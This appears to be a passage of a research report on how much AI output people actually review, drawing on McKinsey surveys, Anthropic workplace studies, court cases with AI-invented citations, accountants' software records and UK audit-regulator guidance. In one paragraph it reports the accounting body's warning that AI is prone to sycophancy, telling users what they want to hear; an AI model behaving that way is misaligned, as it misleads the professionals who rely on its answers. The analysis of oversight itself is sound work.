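| 61–80% | 9% |
| 81–99% | 10% |
| 100% | 27% |

The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding. More than half of respondents chose the lowest or highest band. The lowest band combines organisations that review nothing with those that review one output in five, which is a big difference if the output goes straight to customers.

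Respondents' estimates imply that people review an average of between about 48% and 62% of AI output, not 27%. The low end assumes that every respondent's true figure was at the bottom of the chosen band, and the high end assumes that it was at the top. This range is an average across respondents, not the share of all AI output that people review. According to the online version of McKinsey's *The state of AI*, the 1,491 respondents came from 101 countries, and McKinsey weighted their answers by each country's contribution to global GDP. The weighting adjusts for differences in response rates between countries but not for how much AI output each company produces, so a company that produces a hundred AI images a year can still count as much as one whose chatbot answers a million customers.

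The chart covers 830 respondents and leaves out those who answered "don't know". Since 71% of all respondents said their organisations regularly use generative AI, about 1,060 people should have been eligible for the question. If the other 230 or so answered "don't know", they were roughly a fifth of those asked. This estimate is rough because the 71% is weighted and the 830 is a plain count. "Don't know" would be a sensible answer from someone who works in one department of a large company.

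People who did choose a band may have been counting different kinds of output. McKinsey's examples of output are a chatbot's reply to a customer and an image for marketing. Suppose a company has employees approve all 100 of its AI images but lets its chatbot send 10,000 replies unread. Employees have reviewed about 1% of the output, but the head of marketing could answer 100%, thinking of the images, and the head of customer service could answer zero, thinking of the replies.

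The wording doesn't specify who reviews the output either. McKinsey's "employees review" could cover both an employee who reads their own AI-generated product description before posting it and a second person who formally approves it. The 27% is therefore an estimate of checking in general, and the share of organisations where a second person reviews everything is probably lower.

Respondents in business, legal and other professional services were "much more likely" than others to report that employees review all AI output, though McKinsey gives no figure for them. The type of work may partly explain this, since a consultancy sells reports that someone has to present to a client, while a retailer may use AI mainly to answer thousands of routine questions. Lawyers and accountants also have professional duties concerning the work they sign. Those duties may lead them to review more, but they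 might equally make people reluctant to admit that they used something without reading it.

Questions about policy are a poor guide to how much AI output is checked, because a company can evidently have a good deal of AI governance that doesn't address whether the output is right. In the same survey, 28% of respondents at organisations that use AI said that the chief executive oversees AI governance, by which McKinsey means the policies, processes and technology for using AI responsibly. Larger organisations were much more likely than others to be managing cybersecurity and privacy risks from generative AI, but no more likely to be addressing the accuracy of its output.

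### What McKinsey asked in 2025 and 2026

McKinsey next surveyed 1,993 people in June and July 2025 and asked whether their organisations have "defined processes to determine how and when model outputs need human validation". *The state of AI in 2025* (2025) reports that 65% of what McKinsey calls AI high performers said yes, compared with 23% of the others. High performers are respondents who attribute at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit to AI and report "significant" value from it. Only 109 people qualified, so the 65% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, but the gap is far too wide to be due to chance.

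Combining the two groups gives about 26%, which is close to the 27% from a year earlier but measures whether a company has a process for human validation, not whether people check all of its AI output. A bank with a detailed process under which people validate only loan decisions, and leave the other 95% of its AI output alone, would count towards the 26%. A four-person design studio that has no process because the owner looks at everything would count only towards the 27%.

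McKinsey found that having a process for human validation was among the practices that most distinguished high performers. This association can't show whether validation prevented any errors. Every management practice in the analysis, including having a road map and a workforce plan, was associated with more value from AI, which could happen if well-run companies have more formal processes of all kinds and also make more money. Respondents who think AI is going well may also describe their organisation's practices more generously. Checking may well still help companies profit from AI, by preventing expensive mistakes or by giving staff the confidence to use it for more important work.

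McKinsey published the latest edition, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), in August. It surveyed 1,719 people between 4 May and 8 June. It covers adoption, costs, risks and how widely organisations have deployed agents, but not the share of output that employees review, so it doesn't show whether the 2024 figures have changed.

The question about human validation also changed, and respondents now reported whether their organisation had "determined how and when model outputs need a human in the loop". An organisation could have determined this without defining a process, and a "human in the loop" could approve an agent's action beforehand rather than validate the result. A rise or fall between the two editions could come from either change in wording.

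Repeating the 2024 question would be more useful now because companies are delegating different work to AI. Among organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, the share deploying agents at scale in at least one part of the business rose from 27% in 2025 to 40% in 2026. If an agent updates 300 customer records and writes a one-paragraph summary, an employee who reads only the summary could claim to have reviewed all of the agent's output or almost none of it.

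New adopters also complicate comparisons over time. McKinsey's *AI at work but not at scale* reports that 71% of organisations used generative AI in 2024 and 79% in 2025. If the organisations that started in between review less than the rest, the average level of review would fall even if no organisation changed its habits. McKinsey could separate the effect of new adopters from changes in habits by comparing how the 552 people who took both the 2025 and 2026 surveys answered the same question about review each year.

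The main official figures, the Census Bureau and Eurostat rates given earlier, count businesses that use AI but don't measure whether anyone reviews its output.

### How some of Anthropic's customers organise review

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), published in November, draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviews can show how review fits into a working day, which a percentage can't. Zhang (2026) retells several of the cases in *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板*, an article on the Chinese technology site ifanr.

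At one law firm, AI can now write the first drafts of some documents. The firm worried that junior lawyers who had never written such a document wouldn't be able to judge one, so it has junior and senior lawyers review and revise the drafts together. This gives each draft a second reader, but the arrangement exists largely to train the juniors. If the firm found a quicker way to train them, it might drop the second reader without deciding that the drafts needed less review.

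Another company introduced an AI tool for approving documents. Managers hoped to double the output of each human reviewer and cut the next year's hiring needs by more than 90%. Some reviewers finished a document in two minutes while others still took over ten, and managers considered handing out gift cards to speed people up.

In an eight-hour day without breaks, a reviewer who spends two minutes on each document could review 240, while one who spends ten minutes could review 48. Both would report that they had reviewed all their documents. The faster reviewer may know the documents better or may simply be approving whatever the AI suggests. A company that rewards speed also needs to measure missed errors, or it may end up rewarding reviewers for not reading the documents.

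In other cases, checking was left to whoever received the output. One company's chief investment officer discovered that an AI-generated financial forecast used outdated assumptions. Elsewhere, heavy users of AI sent seven-page AI-written instructions to the IT team and AI-written emails to the whole company, and some colleagues refused to read them. Zhang writes that such an email may take seconds to send and more than ten minutes to understand. It is hard to say how these cases would be counted under McKinsey's question. A colleague's check, even an unrequested one, would qualify as review before use if only sending a document to a customer counts as using it, but not if sending it to a colleague also counts.

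Some people don't know enough to review AI's work properly. A quality inspector at a chemical plant, who had no programming experience, used AI to build a program that monitors filtration rates. People like this sometimes learned only from Claude that their program was written in Python. The inspector can check the program's readings against the plant's instruments, but a rule requiring code review would have to assign the review to someone else.

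These cases show what kinds of arrangement exist, but not how common they are. All 58 companies are customers of one AI provider, which also conducted the study, and companies that tried Claude and gave up on it are presumably missing. The study included 66 interviews, so at least 50 companies had only one. At those companies, the researchers had no second interview to check the first against, such as a reviewer's account to compare with a manager's.

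### Whether a manager can know the share

Managers can learn what review their company requires by reading its rule. To find out what share of AI output people actually review, they need to count how many AI outputs the company used and how many of those someone reviewed before use.

The amount of work delegated to AI may be harder to count than the amount checked, because employees don't always reveal that they used AI. Zhang describes a law firm employee who feared for his job when two partners called him in to discuss his use of AI. The partners wanted to learn how he wrote such good letters with it, but he didn't want to share his methods. At another company, staff hid that AI saved them ten hours a week because they wanted to keep the time for themselves.

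Suppose a manager knows of 1,000 AI outputs and has evidence that someone reviewed 550 of them. If employees produced another 500 without telling anyone, the share reviewed could be from 37%, if nobody reviewed those 500, to 70%, if somebody reviewed them all.

Few of McKinsey's respondents are likely to have had even the incomplete count. In the 2024 survey, fewer than one in five said their organisation tracked well-defined performance measures for its generative AI tools, so most of those who chose a band must have relied on an impression or a company rule. Some of the 27% may have meant that their organisation requires employees to review everything, which is the second row of the insurer's table, not the third.

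Many respondents are also senior and removed from the day-to-day work. McKinsey surveys people at all levels, but in 2026, executives and senior managers made up 72% of the respondents who use AI in their own jobs. They were less likely than middle managers and other staff to report strains such as feeling overwhelmed by the volume of AI output. People who receive less AI output, or have someone else read it, could easily overestimate how carefully their staff review the rest.

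Software teams are better placed to answer. Managers at the company in He and colleagues' study could have chosen the 61–80% band for April 2026 from their records, in which 68% of pull requests had a human review. They would still have had to decide whether to count approvals without a comment, which made up most of that 68%.

Other companies could get a comparable answer without rereading everything. They would need a list of the AI outputs they used, showing when each was used, who reviewed it and when, and any corrections. An auditor could then draw 200 outputs at random from the list and count how many had a review dated before use. If 110 did, the estimate would be 55%, plus or minus about seven percentage points. Planting a few errors in outputs before review would help show whether reviewers read what they approve.

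Neither existing workplace monitoring nor estimates of reading time provide this. Some supervisors in the Anthropic interviews start the day with an AI-generated report on each employee's workload and error rate, but such a report can include only detected errors. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of the week non-technical staff would need to read everything their agents write, but this calculation doesn't show what they actually read.

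## How lawyers, accountants and auditors use and check AI

Lawyers, accountants and auditors had to check work long before AI could draft it. A lawyer is responsible to the court for what a filing contains, and an audit partner is responsible for the audit opinion. If people reliably check AI output anywhere, they are likely to do so in these professions, and McKinsey's respondents in professional services reported more complete review than others. But professionals can break a duty to check, as the insurer's staff in the earlier example broke the rule about claim letters.

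### Who answers for the work

The main guidance for American lawyers is Formal Opinion 512, which the ethics committee of the American Bar Association (ABA) issued in July 2024. According to Vaquill, a legal AI company, the committee warned that lawyers may breach their duty of competence if they use a tool's output without appropriately verifying it themselves. The ABA only advises, while state courts and bar authorities enforce the rules. Some courts have made the duty more specific. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that one state changed its court rules in 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately.

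How much lawyers should check AI's work is debatable. The ABA's committee suggested that a lawyer's past experience with a tool can justify checking it less. An article in the National Law Review calls this inconsistent, because the same opinion describes AI tools as "a rapidly moving target", and experience with an earlier version may not apply to the current one. But redoing everything would cancel the time that AI saves, which supports the committee's view.

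A lawyer's experience with an AI tool is weak evidence of its accuracy, even if the tool never changes. Someone who has checked 20 citations and found no errors could still be using a tool that gets 14% of them wrong. After 300 citations with no errors, the highest plausible error rate falls to about 1%. At that rate, a brief with 30 citations would still have roughly a one-in-four chance of containing a bad one. By the time the lawyer has checked 300 citations, the company may well have replaced the model.

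The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) regulates auditors in Britain. Its standards make both the audit firm and the engagement partner, who leads the individual audit, responsible for audit quality (RPC's *The risks and rewards of AI* gives the standards as ISQM (UK) 1 and ISA (UK) 220). Auditors must also record in the audit file who did each piece of work, who reviewed it and when, so the file contains a record of review much like a pull request.

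Professional codes require accountants who keep a company's books to work with competence and due care. But much bookkeeping is unsigned, and people without a professional qualification do a lot of it, so bookkeeping is a weaker test of professional checking than a court filing or an audit.

### What surveys of lawyers measure

According to Vaquill, 30% of respondents to the ABA's 2024 technology survey reported using AI, and 75% named accuracy as a concern, the most common one. If both questions went to everyone, at least 45% of respondents worried about accuracy but didn't use AI. The 75% is a poor measure of how many lawyers check AI's output, because a worried lawyer might check every citation or avoid AI.

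The 30% is also out of date. Most legal professionals now use general-purpose AI tools at work, according to a 2026 report by 8am, a seller of legal software. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites that report and a Law360 Pulse survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at a firm over the summer) used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Law360 belongs to LexisNexis, which sells legal AI tools, so both surveys come from companies with an interest in the results.

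The 96% applies to summer associates, not lawyers in general, but it matters for checking because somebody usually reviews a summer associate's work. A partner who corrects a student's memo may now be correcting AI output without knowing it. In that case, the partner wouldn't count the memo if a survey asked how much AI output they review.

The same students may be aware of the risk, since Hicks reports that many law students told Thomson Reuters, another seller of legal AI tools, that they worry about relying on AI. Specialised products still need checking. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though these tools look up real documents before they answer. Newer models probably do better. None of these figures measures the share of lawyers who verify the tools' output, or the share of AI-assisted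 work that they verify.

### Court decisions as evidence of failed checks

When a brief cites a case that doesn't exist, either nobody checked the citation before filing or the check failed. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* collects court decisions about such failures from around the world. It includes decisions in which the court found or implied that a party relied on AI-invented material, and a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Charlotin also offers an automated citation checker, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but he is less worried about the problem than most people who quote him.

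The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, from New York in 2023. Two lawyers opposed a motion by citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the other side and the court questioned the cases, the lawyers went back to ChatGPT and submitted text it had invented as copies of the opinions. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

Charlotin's count had reached 2,334 by 23 November, when the ABA's magazine published Robert's (2026) profile of him, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The table compares this with a count from his site in May, one that Vaquill recorded in October, and two from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025).

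| Date | Decisions in the database | Added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

The number of cases per quarter has also fallen, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter has 117 so far, but it isn't over, so that figure can't be compared with the others. Charlotin also keeps finding older decisions, so the third-quarter figure may rise and some of the apparent decline could disappear. The database grew by 150 cases after 10 October but contained only 117 from the whole fourth quarter. If both figures come from the same day, at least 33 of the added cases were from earlier quarters.

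Charlotin largely attributes the decline to better AI models and tools. If he is right, fewer invented cases reach the courts because fewer appear in the drafts, and lawyers may be checking no more carefully than before.

### Why the count gives no failure rate

The number of cases in the database depends on four things:

cases = *N* × *d* × *m* × *r*.

Here *N* is the number of filings that people prepare with AI, *d* is the share of those filings whose drafts contain invented material, *m* is the share of those drafts that get past the filer's checks, and *r* is the share of those failures that a court writes about and Charlotin finds. The failure rate of checking is *m*, but the database gives only the product of all four. Charlotin says he doesn't track all use of AI in court filings, which would give *N*.

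The 376 cases in the database are compatible with very different rates of missed errors, as two made-up sets of assumptions show. Suppose that in the third quarter people filed a million AI-assisted documents, 5% of the drafts contained invented material, and half of the bad drafts that checks missed ended up in the database. Checks would then have missed about 1.5% of the bad drafts. If people instead filed 200,000 documents and 1% of the drafts contained invented material, with the same share ending up in the database, checks would have missed about 38%.

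The trend has the same problem. Cases fell by 19% between the first and third quarters, but if the number of AI-assisted filings doubled over those months, cases per AI-assisted filing fell by 59%.

The count is also a poor measure of lawyers because, as Hicks points out, most of the 2,334 cases involve people representing themselves. A person without a lawyer may have no access to a paid legal database and may not know that a chatbot can invent a case. Their failures show little about whether lawyers' professional duties work.

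Fabricated cases are also easier to find than misrepresented ones. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven cases that the lawyers misrepresented. A court clerk can discover that a case doesn't exist by looking it up, but someone has to read a real case to discover that it doesn't support the argument. The database therefore probably includes a larger share of the fabricated cases than of the misrepresented ones. If AI tools now fabricate fewer cases but still misread real ones, the count could fall faster than the number of bad filings.

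The courts do not always catch the errors either. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that AI hallucinations had also led judges to make mistakes, and that a senator had criticised two of them for publishing faulty rulings.

People who have looked at these cases disagree about how serious the problem is. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," Charlotin told Robert. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, had earlier told Bloomberg Government that the problem was becoming widespread enough to be treated as a core one. Both could be right. A few thousand cases could be a tiny share of all filings and still take up a lot of judges' time, since somebody has to search for each missing case and then decide what to do about the lawyer.

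Comparisons between countries are even less reliable. Of the 2,184 cases in October, Vaquill counts 1,492 in the United States, or 68%. Charlotin told Robert that his coverage of the United States is particularly strong because court records are more accessible there.

British counts of court cases involving AI problems depend heavily on the definition used. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 that involved undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), by the barrister Matthew Lee, had reached 100 cases in October, but it covers the whole UK and includes suspected cases.

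In one of the Bureau's 25 cases, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two oil companies relied on a ruling that AI had invented, which was a failure of checking. In another, a police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot for a "tear-jerking" victim statement that would get the highest sentence. The problem there was the request itself, and checking the output against the facts would not have made it acceptable.

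Without knowing who used AI, a court could estimate how often filings cite cases that don't exist by drawing filings at random and looking up every citation. If 4 of 400 filings cited such a case, the rate would be 1%, with a plausible range from about 0.3% to 2.5%. This check would also count invented cases that no judge had noticed. The rate would cover all filings, however. To calculate one for AI-assisted filings, the court would also need filers to say truthfully whether they had used AI.

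### How accountants respond to AI's suggestions

Unlike a court filing, accounting software can preserve what the AI suggested and whether the accountant changed it. *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2026) uses such records from a company that sells AI accounting software. The software classifies transactions, for example as travel or office supplies, and attaches a confidence score. Choi and Xie analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms and surveyed 277 accountants.

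Nine of the survey's 277 respondents worked for the partner company and nearly all the others used its software, according to Sex, Drugs and Economics' *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), so the survey doesn't measure how many accountants in general use AI. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that about 10% used AI daily and another 10% had never tried it. The answers date from November 2024 and March 2025, so daily use is probably much higher now. Accountants described three consecutive working weeks, according to the Journal of Accountancy, and those descriptions are a better basis for estimating hours than answers about a typical week.

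Choi and Xie found that accountants with more expertise intervened more when the software's confidence was low, which suggests that experienced people focus where errors are likely. This is some of the best evidence outside programming about when professionals override AI. Accountants still tended to follow the AI on uncertain transactions, even when it suggested diverging categories.

In Stanford's own account of the study, *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, Murray (2025) writes that junior staff are more likely to accept AI output at face value even when the software flags it as uncertain. The passage that CFO Dive quotes from the study is more cautious. According to that passage, less experienced accountants may follow the AI when its score is low, but they may also make too little use of its suggestions. A survey that asked only about overreliance would miss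 the second mistake.

People who rarely intervene may still be checking often. Suppose two accountants each receive 100 uncertain suggestions. The first opens all 100 receipts, finds 10 errors and corrects them. The second has a messier client whose transactions produce 20 errors, opens 50 receipts at random and also corrects 10. Both have an intervention rate of 10%, although the second checked half as many suggestions. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know which receipts each accountant opened or how many suggestions were wrong.

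Confidence scores can also help accountants catch most errors while checking few transactions. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 transactions, the software gives 9,000 high scores and gets 1% of them wrong, which makes 90 errors. It gives the other 1,000 low scores and gets 20% wrong, which makes 200. An accountant who carefully checks only the low-scoring transactions reviews 10% of the total but can catch 69% of the errors, while checking a random 10% would catch about 10%. This only works if the scores are reliable, because the accountant doesn't check the high-scoring transactions.

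Choi and Xie found that AI users kept ledgers with 12% more detail and finished their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner. These measures of reporting quality don't show whether people caught the AI's errors, since detailed and early accounts can still be wrong. Sex, Drugs and Economics reports better evidence from a pilot experiment in which randomly chosen participants had AI help with categorising transactions. They worked faster and more accurately than those without it. AI can therefore improve the finished accounts even if people accept some of its mistakes, provided that they would have made more on their own.

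The experiment matters because the firms in the field data had chosen to use AI, and well-run firms may both adopt new software early and keep better books. Choi and Xie acknowledge this problem in their trial registration, which describes a plan to recruit about 300 accountants, with 50 using AI, 50 working without it and the rest only answering a survey. Groups of 50 are too small to measure rare errors precisely.

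There is one hint that AI users spend more time on checking. They spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, or about three and a half hours of a 40-hour week, and more on client communication and quality assurance. Murray gives this as "8.5% less time" on routine processing, which would be a much smaller saving, less than an hour on a ten-hour task. Quality assurance presumably includes checking AI output, but also the work of clients and colleagues.

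Like lawyers, accountants worry about errors, and 62% of those in the survey were concerned about errors and accuracy in AI-generated reporting. AICPA & CIMA's *Accounting Research & AI* (2026) describes a poll at an American accounting conference, where research on audit and accounting questions was the most common use of AI by a substantial margin. The organisation warns that people can rely too much on AI for this research and that AI is prone to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Research answers are also harder to trace than transaction codes, because an accountant can accept a wrong explanation of a standard and then apply it by hand.

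### What the UK's audit regulator found

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) found that none of the UK's six largest audit firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) formally monitored its automated tools to quantify their effect on audit quality. When firms did monitor the tools, they mostly counted how many audit teams used the more popular ones, typically to manage software licences. One firm reported usage against targets.

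The FRC studied all technology that auditors use to assess risks or gather evidence, including ordinary data analysis without AI, so this finding is not specific to AI. Firms had begun to use machine learning to search for unusual transactions. Generative AI was at that point limited to assistants such as chatbots, which fell outside the FRC's definition. The FRC published the report in June 2025, but it sent the firms its questions in April 2024 and met them that summer. It warns that practices may have changed since.

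The firms did have a certification process, in which tools were tested and approved before auditors could use them. All six tested whether a tool worked as intended, for instance by comparing its results with the expected ones. But only two explicitly recorded a tool's limitations in their certification templates, and some older tools had never been through the formal process. Firms acknowledged that AI created risks their existing procedures might not cover, and were planning changes.

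Even when a tool has been certified, somebody still has to check its output on each audit. This matters more for generative AI than for a program that adds up a column, because a model can summarise one contract correctly and leave a crucial clause out of its summary of the next. The FRC found that firms make audit teams responsible for checking that the data they put into a tool are complete and accurate, but it did not count how often the teams checked the data or the results.

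Machine learning tools also make it harder to say how much auditors have reviewed. Suppose a tool scans a million accounting entries and flags 500 as unusual, and the auditors examine all 500. They have reviewed everything the tool flagged but only 0.05% of the entries. Any fraudulent entry the tool missed is among the 999,500 that nobody examined. Checking the flagged entries may well uncover more fraud than checking 500 picked at random, but the firm can only learn what the tool missed by examining some of the unflagged entries too.

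AI's effect on audit quality would be hard to measure, even for a firm that tried. An audit that misses a serious error can look the same as an audit of clean accounts until the error comes out. A firm could randomly give an AI tool to 100 of 200 audit teams and have inspectors grade the audits. If 10 audits with the tool and 15 without it needed improvement, the difference of five percentage points would be well within the margin of error of about nine. That is a reason to run larger or longer trials rather than only count licences.

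An AI tool converted the FRC's review from PDF to a web page, and according to a notice above the text, no human verified the conversion. This is reasonable for a web page because readers who need certainty can go to the original, but it would not be acceptable in an audit.

### The 2026 guidance on generative AI and agents

In March 2026, the FRC followed up with its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance*, which identifies three risks to audit quality: deficient output, misuse of output, and an audit method that doesn't comply with the standards. Summarising board minutes, one of the FRC's example tasks, could involve all three. The AI might leave a lawsuit out of the summary. An auditor might use a summary meant for planning as evidence that there are no lawsuits. Or the firm's method might let auditors read summaries when the standards call for reading the minutes.

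Only the first mistake, the missing lawsuit, is an error in the output. A reviewer who compares the summary with the minutes would find it, but could overlook the other two mistakes even when the summary is accurate.

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* (2026) lists human review as one of four safeguards, alongside system design, certification, and staff education and governance. Firms use professional judgement to decide how much of each to do, so two firms could review very different shares of their AI output and both follow the guidance. According to a summary by the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026), the FRC expects reviewers to be competent enough to spot deficiencies and to watch for automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests. This concern seems sensible, given how accountants in Choi and Xie's study followed uncertain suggestions.

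ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements* explains that the human auditor is always accountable under the auditing standards, and that the guidance doesn't change this. The FRC did not issue the guidance in response to deficiencies it had identified in audits, according to Barbour (2026), in *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies*. That is only mildly reassuring, because the firms weren't measuring the tools' effect on quality when the FRC last examined their monitoring.

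Audit firms employ people who check work for a living, but they can still let AI errors through in their non-audit work. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* (Hale, TechRadar, June 2026) reported that a KPMG publication about AI contained many AI hallucinations. This is not evidence about KPMG's audits, because a marketing report doesn't go through an audit partner's review.

### Use, stated checking and observed checking

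| | How many use AI | What people report about accuracy or checking | What anyone has observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 30% in the ABA's 2024 survey; 96% of summer associates in 2026 | 75% concerned about accuracy in 2024 | Failures that reached a court and led to a decision |
| Accountants | About 10% daily and 10% never, mostly among one company's customers | 62% concerned about errors | Interventions in the software, but not what accountants read before accepting a suggestion |
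| Auditors | Six large UK firms counted the teams that used some tools; the FRC published no rate | Six firms described their procedures to the FRC | Policies, templates and a small sample of tools |

The middle column lists concerns and procedures because the figures from these surveys and reviews don't include the share of people who say they check. Even that share would have the self-report problems already described.

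Auditors are in the best position to fill in the last column. Their files record who reviewed each piece of work, and the FRC's inspectors already read those files. Inspectors could select work that a team had prepared with AI, redo it from the client's original documents, and count the errors that the reviewer had signed off. They would first need to know which work involved AI. The FRC published guidance in June 2025 on documenting AI tools, so the files may increasingly show this.

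## Whether there is enough human time to check AI output

Checking capacity is the time people have to check AI output, divided by the time they would need to check all of it adequately. When it falls below 100%, some output has to go unchecked or be checked less thoroughly.

Capacity can differ from the share of output that people check. Suppose an office worker has ten hours a week for checking. Her AI tools produce 50 emails, which take six minutes each to check, and ten reports, which take two hours each. Checking everything would take 25 hours, so her capacity is 40%. If she starts with the emails, she can check all 50 and two of the reports, or 87% of the 60 outputs. If she starts with the reports, she can check only five of them, or 8% of the outputs. Even with a capacity of 200%, she could spend the time on something else and check nothing.

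### Agents' hours and employees' hours

The most detailed data on capacity come from Anthropic's October 2026 study of its own workforce. Wilmers and colleagues interviewed 17 employees and used employment records, AI usage logs, output measures for different jobs, staff surveys, Slack activity, calendars and interviewers' hiring scorecards. By August, agents that employees directed themselves were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to one, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (박, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of the study.

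The ratio depends on how the researchers counted both kinds of hours. Agents' hours include the time they spend generating text and using tools, added up across subagents (helpers that an agent starts for parts of a task). Employees' hours are the headcount multiplied by 40 a week. If employees worked 50 hours, the ratio would be 4.8 to one. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) explains that the method leaves out any wait longer than 30 minutes. If shorter waits count as agent time, the six hours include some idle time. The ratio also leaves out agents that run without an employee directing them, and including them would raise it.

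Six hours of agent work may take more or less than six hours to check. An agent can run tests for an hour and report one line, or write a forty-page document in ten minutes.

### How long it would take to read everything

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read all the output of their interactive sessions. They started from the number of tokens, the pieces of text that a language model produces, and assumed 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute:

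reading hours = tokens × 0.75 ÷ (250 × 60).

For non-technical employees, the answer was about half the working week. Twenty hours at that speed covers 300,000 words, or 400,000 tokens.

*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), a commentary by a blogger who writes about software and complex systems, gives the hours for four groups of staff. The word counts in the table follow from those hours and the study's assumed reading speed.

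| Group | Reading time per week | Share of a 40-hour week | Words per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 hours | 30% | 180,000 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 hours | 65% | 390,000 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 hours | 108% | 645,000 |
| Engineering and research | 424 hours | 1,060% | 6,360,000 |

As Hochstein points out, a week has 168 hours, so Anthropic engineers couldn't read everything their agents now produce even if they never slept. An engineer who spent a 40-hour week just reading would get through about 9% of it. Developers in METR's early-2025 screen recordings spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. In a 40-hour week that would be 3.6 hours, enough to read less than 1% of what an Anthropic engineer's agents produce.

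Reading at 500 words a minute wouldn't change this conclusion, since engineers would still need 212 hours a week. The estimate depends much more on what counts as output, because an agent's tokens can include commands, abandoned drafts and messages to other agents as well as the finished work. If only one word in twenty ended up in something a person would use, engineers would have about 21 hours of reading a week and the average non-technical employee would have one. But these figures assume 250 words a minute, a speed for ordinary prose, and few people could check a program or a tax schedule that fast.

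### What people do while agents wait

Agents spend about 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions waiting for a person, according to *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, in Fortune) and *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news site). Fortune's summary of the article changes this to 80% of delays, which is a different quantity. If an hour-long session includes ten minutes of delays and a person causes eight of those minutes, the person causes 80% of the delay, but the agent spends only 13% of the session waiting for them.

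The 80% figure doesn't show how much checking people do while agents wait. Suppose someone directs five agents and spends 12 minutes of each hour on each one, reading its work and writing its next instruction. If each agent then works for 12 minutes and waits for the other 48, it waits 80% of the time even though the person works the whole hour. The figure would also be 80% if someone gave a single agent a 12-minute job and left for 48 minutes.

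Hochstein notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It may not matter much, because an idle agent could cost the company very little, while a person who approves work faster to keep it busy could let through an expensive mistake.

Agents also use up human attention by making minor requests sound urgent. One Anthropic engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. Hochstein connects this to an argument from older automation research that a machine needs some model of what its human partners are doing to work well with them. Without one, an agent can't judge when an interruption is worthwhile, so the engineer has to spend time working out which requests matter before dealing with any.

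Employees have responded by building tools to manage their agents, which the study calls meta-work. Meta-work made up 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 and 22% in spring 2026, according to 华尔街见闻. The infrastructure group had the highest share, at 29%. An automatic classifier made these estimates from a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries, according to 박. It counted sessions as meta-work when people wrote reusable instructions for Claude, planned or reviewed other agents' work, built dashboards, or documented how they work.

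The figure is the share of sessions spent on meta-work, although Hochstein describes it as a measure of time. Sessions can differ greatly in length, since setting up a dashboard could take all afternoon while asking for an email takes a minute. Token Runner reports that a fifth of the answers to an open-ended question in Anthropic's April survey described a shift from doing work to managing Claude, which is better evidence about how people experience their jobs.

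Meta-work takes time that people could have spent reading output, but it can still increase how much output they can check. If a dashboard correctly shows that three of 200 jobs failed, a person can go straight to those three. Some employees have one agent review another's work, which may also show people where to look.

The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Someone who used to spend ten hours a week in meetings would now have two fewer hours for everything else, including checking AI output.

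### Whether unread output is unchecked

Anthropic's engineers almost certainly leave most of their agents' output unread, but they can still check it without reading it all. If an agent opens thirty files to find one setting, the engineer only needs to confirm the setting and can skip the agent's notes on the other 29 files. If an agent writes a program to calculate shipping costs, she can run it on orders whose costs she already knows. This may catch an error she would have missed by reading the code.

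People can also check the system that produces answers instead of checking each answer. InfoQ (2026) reports that Claude handles about 95% of Anthropic's internal data queries with about 95% accuracy, which the company credits mainly to clear definitions and well-managed data. Analysts can estimate accuracy from a sample of answers, and fixing a faulty definition improves even the answers nobody has checked. But about one answer in twenty is still wrong, and an employee can't tell from the overall rate whether the answer on her screen is one of them.

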